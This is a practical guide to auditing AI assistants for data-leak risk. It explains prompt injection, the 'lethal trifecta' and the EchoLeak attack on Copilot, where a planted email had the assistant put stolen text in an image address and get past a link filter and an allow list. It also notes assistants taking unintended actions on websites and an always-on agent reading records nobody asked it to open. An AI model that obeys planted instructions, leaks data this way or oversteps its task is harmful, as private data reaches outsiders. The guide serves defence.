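# How to Audit Your Own Use of AI Assistants for Data-Leak Risk

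## How an AI assistant can leak private data

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests and may also read connected data, browse the web, run code or act for its user. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Early versions worked only with what the user typed. Current ones usually offer connectors (called apps in some products), which let the assistant read from or act in another service such as mail, a file store or a calendar. For example, the assistant can fetch the messages relevant to a meeting, so the user no longer has to find them and paste them in.

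An AI assistant with access to a mailbox reads contracts, payroll figures and password resets alongside messages from strangers. If the assistant can also send information out, a stranger can write a message that gets it to send them the contracts. An audit checks methodically for this risk by examining which assistants people use, what each one can read, whose text reaches it and how information could get out. Auditors don't need programming skills or security training, but they do need a working idea of how such a leak happens, because someone who pictures a hacker guessing passwords will look in the wrong places.

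### One stream of text

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Suppose an accountant asks an assistant to summarise the week's messages about a client. The product combines the vendor's standing instructions, the accountant's request, the emails its search found and perhaps the result of a calendar lookup into one long text, which it sends to the model.

Labels called role tags mark where each part of the text begins and where it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how these tags are supposed to work. The vendor's instructions outrank the user's request, which outranks anything a tool returns. An email found through a search carries the tool label, so the model should use it as information and never obey instructions in it.

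AI assistants sometimes follow instructions in material they read as if their user had written them. Such text is called prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the term to September 2022, when the software developer Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack that slips database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. Both attacks work because the system does not keep instructions apart from data. Prompt injection is harder to prevent, though. A database programmer can pass a visitor's text through a slot whose contents the database never executes, but a language model has no such slot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that natural language also has no fixed format, so a filter cannot simply check that incoming text has the right one.

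In the earliest cases, users typed the overriding instruction themselves, usually to make a chatbot misbehave. Brodt and colleagues call this direct injection. Indirect injection, the form that matters for an audit, appeared in 2023 and makes the user the victim. An outsider plants text in a web page, document or email, and the assistant later retrieves it while doing a task for the user. One planted page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

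Ye and colleagues studied four models to find out why the labels fail. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels, then trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label itself. The team then ran it on real conversations. When text in the style of a user's request was placed under the tool label, the classifier still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. In these models, then, the internal signal that marks text as the user's depends mostly on the text's style and little on its label.

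The same measurement predicted how often data theft succeeded. The researchers wrote 212 different framings around one fixed command to send a file to an outside server, hid them in randomly chosen web pages and had an assistant summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the assistant sent the file 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The framings that scored in the top 5% on this measure all claimed in some form that the text came from the user, and that claim alone was enough to change how the model internally represented the text.

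These internal measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular commercial assistant. Another of their experiments gives more reason for concern about relying on vendors' test scores. Standard planted commands succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one. When the team added forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to tell where text comes from. Newer models may well resist this particular forgery, but resistance based on recognising familiar attacks has to be developed separately for each new wording.

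Vendors also place filters in front of the model to catch planted instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each new wording counts as an independent try, an attacker with fourteen wordings has a slightly better than even chance of getting one through, and an attacker with fifty has a chance of about 92%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures does better than these figures, and email costs almost nothing to send. An auditor should therefore assume that any assistant will sometimes follow a stranger's instruction, and work out what it could do when that happens.

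### Three routes to the wrong person

Exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone who should not have it. Two of the three common routes happen without anyone trying to steal the data.

Users can disclose data themselves, even when the assistant does exactly what they ask. An employee might paste a client's medical letter into a free chatbot under a personal account, or share a link to a conversation without remembering its earlier messages. The audit addresses direct disclosure mainly in its first step, the inventory of assistants and data, which tends to reveal products that nobody had approved. It also relies on rules about which data may go into each product.

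Unlike the other routes, prompt injection requires an attacker. Text from an outsider causes the assistant to collect private data and pass it on, while the user does nothing unusual and may not notice. Most of the audit addresses this risk by finding where outsiders' text can get in and how data can get out, connecting these into complete paths, then testing and cutting those paths.

An assistant can also leak data by mistake, without any attacker. It can attach the wrong file, pick the wrong Sam from the address book or enter a private detail in a public form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the company's Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, with minimal real-world impact. Searching for strangers' text doesn't prevent such errors, but the list of ways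 data can leave helps, as does a note of which connectors permit write actions. Write actions change something in a service or send something, while read actions only fetch information. Giving an assistant fewer ways to send data reduces the chance of an accidental leak.

Prompt injection deserves the largest share of the effort because an attacker can use it to make the assistant find the most valuable data within reach and send it to someone who wants it. An accidental leak is less targeted, and the recipient may well delete what they receive.

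### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of external communication in one assistant. An auditor can list each of these. A private data source is anything the assistant can read that would do harm if an outsider saw it. An untrusted input is any content the assistant receives that an outsider could have written or changed. An outbound channel is any feature through which information can reach an outsider, including features not meant for sending. If an assistant has access to at least one of each, there is a path through which private data can leak.

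Theft by injection requires untrusted input, a private data source and an outbound channel, so removing any one of them prevents it, however the attack is worded. Without untrusted input, the attacker's instruction never reaches the assistant. Without a private data source, the assistant may follow the instruction but has nothing worth taking. Without an outbound channel, the assistant may include the payroll file in its answer, but the answer stays on the user's screen. This rule is more useful to a non-specialist than advice on recognising attacks, because it doesn't require predicting what the attacker will write.

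But the part has to be truly absent. An assistant with no connectors still has a private data source if the user types something confidential into the session (one conversation or task, including everything the assistant can read and do during it). Closing the outbound channels stops theft but not injection, so a planted instruction could still make the assistant delete a file or give its user a false answer.

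People often set up the combination without noticing. Willison's example is a single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read private code as well as public issue reports, which anyone can file. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed changes, in a way that exposed the private code to outsiders. Access to a mailbox comes close, since it gives the assistant both strangers' text and private correspondence and lacks only a way to send data out.

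By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Users who combine connectors from different suppliers get less help, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination. Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether. That is hard for someone whose job depends on an assistant that reads mail and files, so an audit often has to settle for removing the riskiest leak paths first. The Rule of Two, a related design rule, helps rank them.

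### EchoLeak

On June 11, 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. It allowed the first known zero-click attack on a major AI assistant, meaning that the victim did not have to open a message or click on anything. According to the discoverers' own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot could search the user's mailbox, cloud storage, office files, internal websites and Microsoft Teams chat history. Outsiders had no access to Copilot, but they could email people who did.

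The attack used a single email, which needed no attachment and could come from any sender. It read like a note on office procedure for a human colleague and never mentioned an AI, so it got past the classifier Microsoft ran to catch instructions aimed at Copilot. The email was also long, with sections on many everyday office subjects, so that Copilot's search would retrieve it for many different questions.

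The email had no effect until the victim asked Copilot a routine work question. Copilot then retrieved the email because it seemed relevant, along with internal material related to the question, and combined it all in the same stream of text. The planted instructions were for the model to pick out the most sensitive information available to it. According to Ravia, the attacker could steal anything in the session, including the earlier conversation and any files and messages Copilot had retrieved.

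Getting the data out was harder because Copilot could not send email on its own. The instructions had it include an image in its answer, with the stolen text in the image's web address. Browsers load images automatically by sending the full address to the server that holds the image, and whoever runs that server can read the address in its logs. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them. Microsoft also had an allow list, a list of the only addresses or services an assistant may contact. The list blocked the attacker's server but included a Teams service that would fetch any address a browser passed to it. The browser sent its request to that service, and Microsoft's own server relayed it to the attacker.

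The victim saw an answer that did not cite the email as a source, because the planted instructions forbade it. Reddy and Gujral write that the only visible trace would have looked like a broken link or image. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that administrators saw no more than users did. Aim Labs notified Microsoft of the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May. Neither company found any sign that criminals had used the flaw.

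If demonstrations by researchers count, EchoLeak was not the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product. Reddy and Gujral say it was, but EchoLeak was itself a demonstration, and on the day it was disclosed Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the assistant at the hostile material or the attacker could extract only a restricted kind of data.

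An auditor in early 2025 could have found this path without knowing anything about link formats or Teams services, by noting that Copilot read mail from outside, read internal files, and displayed images in its answers. Most people would overlook the images, since showing a picture does not look like sending a message. But Ravia states that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator's setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented the attack. The organisation did control how much data was at risk, because Copilot could read whatever its user could read, including every shared folder if the employee had access to them all.

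Microsoft's fix closed one chain, but researchers kept finding others. In 2026, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that needed one click from the victim, and on Reprompt, an earlier one-click attack by the same researcher, which Microsoft patched in January 2026. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An auditor cannot expect to know the next chain in advance, but can see the ingredients it will need, so the audit records those.

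### The order of the audit

In this audit, you make lists and join them into paths before you test or change anything. Testing first works badly because people test only the leaks they have already thought of. Each step produces a written record that you use in the next step.

| Step | What the auditor does | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every assistant in use, its connectors and the private data sources it can reach | Inventory, one row per assistant |
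| Ways in | Marks where text that an outsider could have written reaches each assistant | List of untrusted inputs |
| Ways out | Lists every feature through which information could reach an outsider | List of outbound channels |
| Tracing | Joins the lists into complete paths and ranks them | Ranked list of paths |
| Testing | Plants a canary, a unique and worthless piece of data whose appearance in the wrong place reveals a leak | Test log with dates, settings and results |
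| Cutting | Removes one part of a path, then repeats the test | Change log with results before and after |
| Repeating | Goes through the lists again on fixed dates and after any change of product or connector | Dated review sheet |

A spreadsheet is enough for this. Each entry should include the date and the name of the person who checked it, because vendors add features without much notice and an undated "no" may be too old to trust. If the auditor could not find an answer, the entry should read "unknown", and later steps should treat that channel as open.

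The one exception to this order is when the inventory turns up something plainly dangerous, such as a forgotten assistant with full access to the company mailbox and permission to send from it. In that case, it is sensible to disconnect it that day and write the reason in the change log.

Language models can respond differently to the same prompt, so if a canary doesn't leak in a test, that shows only that the path did not leak in that run, under those settings. The log should state how many times the auditor ran the test. A path that passed should stay on the ranked list until somebody cuts the path itself.

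The finished record is sensitive because it names the organisation's most valuable data and the easiest ways to reach it. An attacker would want an assistant to fetch it, so it should be stored where none of the listed assistants can read it. It should also describe data sources without copying their contents.

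## Listing the assistants in use and the private data each can reach

Each row of the inventory should describe one version of a product, signed in to one account and running in one place. A product name alone is too broad, because "ChatGPT" can mean a chat window that reads only what its user types or an agent that works through a mailbox. Someone who uses ChatGPT with both a work account and a private one needs at least two rows, plus another if the desktop version can open files on the laptop.

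The table below lists the columns, with the entries a self-employed bookkeeper might make for one row.

| Column | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant and version | Product name and the mode or tab in use | ChatGPT, Work tab |
| Account | Sign-in address, and whether it is for work or private use | Office address |
| Plan | Subscription level, because features and training rules depend on it | Plus |
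| Where it runs | The maker's cloud, a named computer or both, and the devices used to open it | OpenAI's cloud, opened from laptop and phone |
| Connectors | Each connected service and the account behind it | Gmail (office), Google Drive (private) |
| Permissions | What the service granted, and when the assistant asks first | Gmail: read and send; asks before sending |
| Other private data | Memory, past chats, saved files, signed-in sites, files on the computer | Memory on; old client files saved; signed in to tax portal |
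| Sensitivity | Highest level on the scale below, with the reason | 3: password resets in mail |
| Held elsewhere | Training setting, and other companies with access | Training off; no other company |
| Owner | The person who can change the settings and answers for the row | The bookkeeper |
| Checked | Date and initials | December 5, 2026, MK |

The permissions column needs one entry for what the assistant can do and another for when it must ask first. When a user connects Gmail, Google grants the assistant powers such as reading and sending mail. A separate setting in the assistant controls when it must ask before using them. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists the choices as "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and, for some apps, "Allow all actions". Changing this setting affects only when ChatGPT asks. An assistant set to "Always ask" still has access to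 the whole mailbox, and a single careless approval is enough for it to use that access.

Users often cannot choose permissions individually. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, anyone connecting Google apps must approve every permission requested for the apps they select, though they can select fewer apps. People tend to forget which permissions they approved, so the auditor should copy them from the screen.

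### One name, several assistants

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on July 9, 2026. Seven weeks later, Willison (2026) described what it could do in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, mostly from experiment, and called it "extraordinarily confusing". The name covers two products. The cloud version, available on the web and in the phone app, runs on OpenAI's machines. The local version comes with the desktop app, formerly called Codex, and can open files and run programs on the user's computer. Both require a subscription of at least $20 a month.

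Willison found that the cloud version can write and run code that connects to the internet, apparently to any address by default, whereas ordinary Chat blocks such connections. It also has a full Chrome browser that can load sites and fill in forms. It can run prompts on a schedule, so it may read data when nobody has it open.

The most important difference for the inventory is how the cloud version stores files. Ordinary Chat gives each conversation a fresh storage area that no other conversation can open. Work gives each session its own folder, keeps the folder afterwards and lets every other Work session read it. Willison had 171 such folders. Suppose a user uploads a tax return to Work in September to have the figures checked, then asks Work in December to compare hotel websites. The December session can open the tax return, although the user gave that session nothing private and has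 probably forgotten the file.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added dots to ChatGPT, which are agents that keep working between conversations. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each dot has its own cloud computer, can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and can work directly on its owner's laptop with permission. Owners can also message it from Slack and Teams. When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help. Its connections to the owner's apps are then read-only, which prevents it from sending messages through them but does not limit what it reads. One early tester's dot went through business records that nobody had asked it to open, noticed that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for approval to send it.

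These versions differ enough to need separate rows:

| Version | Where it runs | Files it can open | Browser | Can work unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | OpenAI's cloud | Those in the conversation, its project and connected services | None of the kind Work has | Little |
| Work, web or phone | OpenAI's cloud | Also those saved by earlier Work sessions | Cloud browser with its own sign-ins | Yes |
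| Work, desktop app | The user's computer | Also local files, with permission | Built-in browser, or the user's Chrome through an extension | While the computer is on |
| Dot | Its own cloud computer | Those in connected apps, and on the laptop with permission | Cloud browser with its own sign-ins | Yes, continuously |

It is just as hard to say where other makers' products run. Anthropic describes a browser built into the Claude desktop app that Claude can use for tasks in Cowork, a mode for longer jobs. The Cowork session runs in the cloud, but the browser works only while the desktop app is open and online. The "where it runs" entry for that row should list both the cloud and the desktop app.

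Rows also go out of date quickly. Until August 2026, OpenAI's documentation said that the cloud browser would not accept credentials or sign in anywhere. An auditor who wrote "cannot sign in to websites" early that month would have been right. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that the browser gained a sign-in form on August 25. On December 2, dots became able to sign in with saved passwords.

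### Four places to look

Start with the assistant's own settings. In ChatGPT, open Settings > Plugins and select each app or plugin in turn. (Some versions show "Apps" instead.) If "Connected accounts" appears, write down every account under it, because some apps accept several, and a private Google Drive may be connected alongside the office one. Then check these pages:

- Settings > Personalization > Memory, for what ChatGPT has remembered
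- Settings > Cloud browser, for the sites it may open and the browser data it has kept
- Settings > Passwords, for any connected password manager
- Settings > Data Controls, for the use of conversations in training

Selecting a dot's avatar at the top of the conversation opens the Activity view, which lists what the dot is doing and has done. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) checked most of these menu names against OpenAI's help pages on December 3. Other assistants have similar pages under names such as "connectors", "extensions" or "integrations". The list should also include scheduled tasks. Eligible users of Work can set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel, and each of these tasks reads its source on an ongoing basis.

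To complete the inventory for a shared workspace, a ChatGPT Business administrator can open the Admin Console and select the workspace, then Plugins. OpenAI enables many apps there by default, but an enabled app reads nothing from a mailbox until somebody connects one. The inventory should distinguish available apps from connected ones, or it will fill up with hundreds of apps that nobody uses.

Next, look from the other end, at the accounts that hold the data. An assistant's settings show only what that assistant has connected. A Google account lists every outside app with access to it, including AI tools that the user tried for an afternoon two years ago. Google gives the steps as follows:

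1. Open the linked apps page of the Google Account.
2. Select "Access to your Google Account". To narrow the list, choose "Access to" and a product such as Gmail or Drive.
3. Select an app, then "See details", and copy what it can reach into the inventory.

The same page shows two other kinds of link, which are easy to confuse with this one. "Sign in with Google" lets someone log in to another service with their Google account. "Linked account" gives Google access to an account at another company, so that account belongs in the row for Google's own assistant if the assistant can use it. An app can have more than one kind of link.

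Microsoft's account website lists the apps and services that have access to a personal account. People with a work or school account can check the My Apps portal, and their administrator can see the whole organisation's apps under "Enterprise applications" in the Entra admin centre. ChatGPT connects to iCloud Mail with an app-specific password, which the user creates in their Apple account for a single program. This connection will not appear on Google's or Microsoft's pages, so it needs a separate check.

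Accounting packages, customer databases and marketing tools often keep their own lists of connected apps. Vista Social, a tool for managing social media accounts, lists apps including Claude, ChatGPT and the programming assistant Cursor, and shows when each was connected and last used. The date of last use is particularly helpful because a connection that nobody has used for months is easy to give up.

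An app can also reach data through another app. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* explains that an outside application can ask for access to data and actions in a user's ChatGPT account. For example, a website built with ChatGPT can request access to the user's connected apps. Google's list of apps with account access might then show only ChatGPT, even though another application was getting data through it.

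The next step is to list browser extensions and the sites each one can read. In Chrome, this information is in each extension's details, under Extensions > Manage Extensions in the three-dot menu. The list should cover every profile in every browser on every computer. It should also include extensions unrelated to AI, because any extension with permission to read all websites can read a conversation with an assistant on a web page.

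In December 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users on Chrome, had been copying its users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants. The publisher had added this feature in an update that July. Chrome installs updates automatically, so people who had chosen the extension for privacy began sending out their chats without doing anything. The copying continued even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge in its store. An auditor would have found it by listing every extension able to read the assistant's pages, rather than only those with "AI" in the name.

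The last place to look is software the team already had. Makers of mail programs, document editors, PDF readers, meeting services and customer databases have added assistants to them, often without a new login or a separate bill. The team can find these by searching the settings of each program and subscription for "AI", "assistant" and the maker's own name for the feature. Participant lists from past meetings can show note-taking bots. Card statements show paid tools that don't appear in any settings, and asking each colleague in a friendly way can identify the ones they use under personal accounts.

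### Private data beyond the connectors

Connectors are the easiest part of an assistant's access to list, because mail, files and calendars usually appear among them by name. Calendars deserve more attention than they get, since an entry title such as "call with insolvency adviser" reveals a secret, and invitations often include dial-in codes and attachments.

An assistant's memory can hold copies of material from all these services. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. A detail from an email can therefore come up in an unrelated conversation. Some sources block this, so the auditor should read the Memory page to see what is there. The auditor can't fully check dots, because users "currently cannot view,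 delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to OpenAI as quoted by Xcelcor. The entry for a dot's memory should read "unknown", and the row should have the same sensitivity as the most private source the dot has ever been able to read.

Projects can also hold private data. A project groups chats and reference files for one piece of work, and a new Work chat started from a ChatGPT project uses the project's context. If a project contains a client's contract, every chat in that project can probably use it.

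A local assistant can have wider access than any connector. If it can open the user's folders, it can read last year's bank statements in the Downloads folder, the spreadsheet called "logins", and access keys, which are long codes that programs use in place of passwords and often keep in plain text files. It can also read local copies of cloud files, so declining to connect Dropbox or OneDrive gives little protection if the same files are in a folder the assistant can open. The audit should list the folders the assistant has permission to use and search them for words such as "password", "key" and "passport".

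Some assistants can also see the screen. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that, on a Mac, ChatGPT's feature for operating other programs needs the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. The Privacy & Security page of System Settings lists every program with these permissions. The guide also describes Computer History, which helps ChatGPT recall earlier work from apps and websites. If it is on, ChatGPT's row should include whatever the user normally has open, such as a bank's website or a medical form, even if no connector gives access to it.

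Signed-in browser sessions are the last kind of reach to record. When someone logs in to a website, the site leaves a cookie in the browser, a small file that keeps them logged in. An assistant using that browser can read whatever the site shows to the account holder. The question for the inventory is whose browser it uses:

- ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps its own sessions. It cannot use the accounts already signed in on the user's device, but a session the user starts there may remain active for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.
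- The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app also keeps its own logins, separate from Chrome's, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
- An extension that works in the user's everyday browser may have every site where the user is already logged in.

OpenAI keeps passwords from the model when a user signs in through its secure form or approves a saved login from the password manager 1Password. The session cookie remains, though, and Notebookcheck points out that it is enough to enter the account without the password or the second code. The user approves a saved login only once, and the dot then stays signed in. Users can see where ChatGPT has sessions by opening Settings > Cloud browser and selecting Cookies under Browser data. Clearing a site's data there signs the assistant out. Passwords that users paste into a chat or a document have none of these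 protections, so past chats are worth searching too.

### Inherited permissions and forgotten folders

Most connected assistants, like Copilot in EchoLeak, can open anything the connected account can open, including folders the user does not know exist.

Most accounts gain access to more files over time. A colleague shares a salary folder for an afternoon and never withdraws access, someone sends a link that works for everyone in the company, or a person changes jobs within the firm and keeps access to the old team's files. This didn't matter much when people had to remember where a folder was to find it, but an assistant searches everything the account can open and brings up the salary file if it matches the question. In small firms, the founder's account can usually open the most files, and the founder is often the first to connect an assistant to it.

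You can find such folders by signing in to the file store with the account the connector uses and looking through "Shared with me" and any shared drives, oldest entries first. You can then use the store's own search box to look for words that mark private files, such as "salary", "passport", "diagnosis", "settlement" and the names of major clients. You should assume the assistant can find anything that account can. It is better not to ask the assistant to run the search, because its answer would copy the private material into a chat, and possibly into its memory, and might omit files the assistant can still reach.

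Connectors differ in whether they include shared mailboxes and colleagues' calendars. If the maker's documentation does not make this clear, the auditor should record them as "unknown" and count them as reachable. A few connectors use a single connection that an administrator set up for the whole workspace. The auditor should ask the administrator which permissions that connection has.

### A three-level sensitivity scale

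The scale ranks each private data source by how harmful it would be if an outsider read it. Three levels are enough for a small team, and finer grades mostly lead to disagreement over which one to assign.

| Level | What would follow from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild awkwardness, little cost | Draft advertisements, meeting times without details, internal notes on a public event |
| 2 | Lost money, a broken promise or an unhappy client | Quotes and price calculations, client correspondence, unpublished accounts, a product plan |
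| 3 | Access to further systems, lasting harm to a person or a legal duty to report | Passwords and access keys, payroll, identity documents, medical letters, legal case files |

Each source gets the level of the worst item it is likely to contain. A mailbox that receives password-reset links is at level 3 even if the rest of it is newsletters, because someone who can read a reset link in time can take over the account it belongs to. Most people's main mailboxes will therefore be at level 3. If every source is at level 3, the scale no longer distinguishes them, and they need narrower descriptions. "Google Drive" might be three sources: a client folder at level 2, a staff folder at level 3 and a marketing folder at level 1. These narrower entries are accurate only if the connector can limit the assistant's access to particular folders, which many connectors cannot do.

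Combined sources can be more sensitive than any one of them. Kumar notes in *Privacy programs can't see AI connectors* that an assistant asked what is happening with an account may draw on several systems and give an answer that may contain sensitive information no single system held. Suppose a calendar shows that the director is meeting a lawyer on Thursday, a shared folder has a new file on redundancy terms, and a chat thread mentions one department. Each source might rate a 2, but from all three an outsider can tell who is about to lose their job. When one assistant reads several level 2 sources about the same people, rating the row at level 3 is reasonable.

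### What other companies hold

The assistant's maker stores its own copies of chats, uploaded files, memories and browser sessions on its servers. The inventory should record how long the maker keeps them and what it may do with them.

Whether OpenAI trains its models on ChatGPT data depends on the plan. By default, it does not train on workspace data from Business, Enterprise and Edu customers. On personal plans, including Pro, it may use eligible conversations if "Improve the model for everyone" is on under Settings > Data Controls. Xcelcor reports that this setting also covers the actions a dot takes and data from connected apps, though OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* notes that some sources have further restrictions. A small firm whose staff each pay for their own Plus subscription should therefore check the setting in every account.

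Turning training off does not delete anything, and it does little to prevent theft by prompt injection, which takes data from a live session. The setting is worth recording mainly because it can affect how long the maker keeps data. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep new consumer chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and for 30 days after deletion otherwise. Retention periods can also change for reasons outside the maker's control. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and the order covered new chats until that September.

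Connected services receive data as well as supply it. When ChatGPT uses an app, OpenAI may pass it relevant parts of the conversation and, if Memory is on, relevant memories. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the design service Canva for a business flyer, and Canva may learn from the user's memories that the business is dog-walking. The same mechanism could pass on something more sensitive, such as a client's name. The app's provider then handles the data under its own terms. A user who later removes an outside app's access to a Google account may still need to ask the app's provider to delete the data it already holds.

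Companies that make connectors also hold access tokens. When a user approves a connection, the service issues a token, a code that lets the connector in from then on without a password. Anyone who steals the token can use it the same way. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat tool for company websites. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Google's threat intelligence team found that the attackers exported data from many Salesforce customers from August 8 to at least August 18, then searched it for passwords and access keys. The attackers also used tokens from Drift's email connector to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

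A service issues the token after sign-in, so two-factor sign-in did not protect the customers. They had not lost a password, and the attackers did not need prompt injection. One victim, the internet company Cloudflare, searched the stolen text of its support cases and found 104 of its own access tokens, so a source that most people would have put at level 2 contained level 3 material.

Drift's customers could not have prevented the break-in, but with an inventory they would have known on the first day that Drift held a token, what the token gave access to, and who could revoke it. The "held elsewhere" column is for recording this information. Each connector's entry should include the company that runs it, which may not be the assistant's maker, and when anyone last used it.

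### What people most often miss

Data that an assistant has already received and kept is probably the easiest to overlook. In ChatGPT, disconnecting an app only stops future access through that account. Existing and archived chats, saved files, the Memory summary and other saved memories all remain, and the user has to delete them separately. If an administrator has set up a connection that copies and indexes files for the whole workspace, that connection can keep running for other authorised users after one person disconnects. Deleting a chat or turning Memory off does not disconnect any app.

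An existing data inventory will not show these leftovers. Kumar argues that most privacy programmes assume known and stable data flows, while an assistant selects what to gather when it receives a request. A firm may accurately record that its contracts are in one folder on one server, yet still have clauses from them in an assistant's memory, the saved files of an old session and a forgotten project.

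Before closing the inventory, it helps to consider what the assistant in each row could still read about clients, staff or money if someone disconnected every connector today. That data belongs in the "other private data" column. If the column is empty for an assistant that people have used for months, somebody should recheck its memory, saved files and list of signed-in sites.

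## Finding where outsiders' text gets in

For every item an assistant reads, the auditor checks whether someone outside the circle of trust could have written or changed any of it. The circle of trust is the people already allowed to see everything the assistant can see. For someone who works alone, that is only the user. In a small firm, it might be three partners who share all their files. Clients, suppliers and friends are outside the circle, however honest they are, because the user never meant to let them give the assistant instructions.

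An item goes on the list of untrusted inputs if any of its text comes from an outsider, even if everything in it looks harmless. For example, staff may write nearly all of a customer record, but if the customer filled in one field, the assistant reads an outsider's text whenever it opens that record.

Most connected assistants read many such items, so it helps to give each one a trust label:

- Only I can write it. A private notes file is an example.
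- Known people can write it. The auditor could name everyone able to add or change text, such as the members of a shared folder.
- Anyone can write it. A stranger can get text in without permission, as with a mailbox.

Items with the second label belong on the list even if everyone named is a colleague, because an attacker who takes over one colleague's account can write there. A source gets the third label if the auditor can't tell who can write to it.

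### The catalogue of inputs

The table lists the usual inputs, with the label each one normally gets.

| What the assistant reads | How an outsider's text gets in | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound mail | Anyone who has the address can write. Subject lines, sender names and attachments count as well as the message. | Anyone |
| Calendar | An invitation has a title, a location and room for notes. Many calendars show it before the recipient accepts. | Anyone, or known people if the calendar ignores strangers' invitations |
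| Shared files and comments | Every editor can change the text, and commenters can add to it. | Known people, or anyone if an open link allows editing |
| Web pages | The site's owner writes them, along with people who post listings, reviews and comments. | Anyone |
| Search results | Site owners influence the titles and summaries, and the results can lead the assistant to pages the user never chose. | Anyone |
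| Support tickets and web forms | Strangers type into fields that later look like the company's own records. | Anyone |
| PDFs and images | The author can include text that people don't see. | That of the least trusted person who worked on the file |
| Meeting transcripts | Outside participants add whatever they say or type in the chat. | Known people, or anyone if the meeting was open |
| Links that open an assistant | The author of the link may be able to write the request. | Anyone |
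| Connector descriptions | The company that runs the connector writes them and may change them later. | Known people |
| Memories and saved files | The assistant may have stored text from any of the other inputs. | That of the least trusted source it has read |

It is easy to label shared files as more trustworthy than they are. Some file stores let anyone who knows a person's email address share a file with them, and a connector may search that file along with the rest. The "Shared with me" page, already used in the inventory to find forgotten private folders, is therefore worth checking again for files from strangers.

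A website's reputation is a poor guide to who wrote the text on it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions found. Another 17.6% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job postings, and 1.8% were in user comments, so even a respectable job site can carry an instruction that its owner has never read.

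Connector descriptions are probably the input that users see least. A connector's maker supplies a short text explaining to the model what the connector does, and this text goes into the model's stream alongside everything else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which plugin documentation biased a model's choices. In the paper's own experiments, a provider knew nothing about the user and could write only the text attached to its own product. That text still made simulated users more likely to accept the product in all 18 combinations of test environment and user. The provider gained a sale and stole no data, but a dishonest connector maker would have the same opportunity to influence a model. The auditor should note who makes each connector and treat an unfamiliar maker as "anyone".

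### ForcedLeak and the public form

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that work with the customer records it stores. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website for potential customers to enter their details. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that they might be conference attendees or the targets of a marketing campaign. Their entries go straight into the company's customer database.

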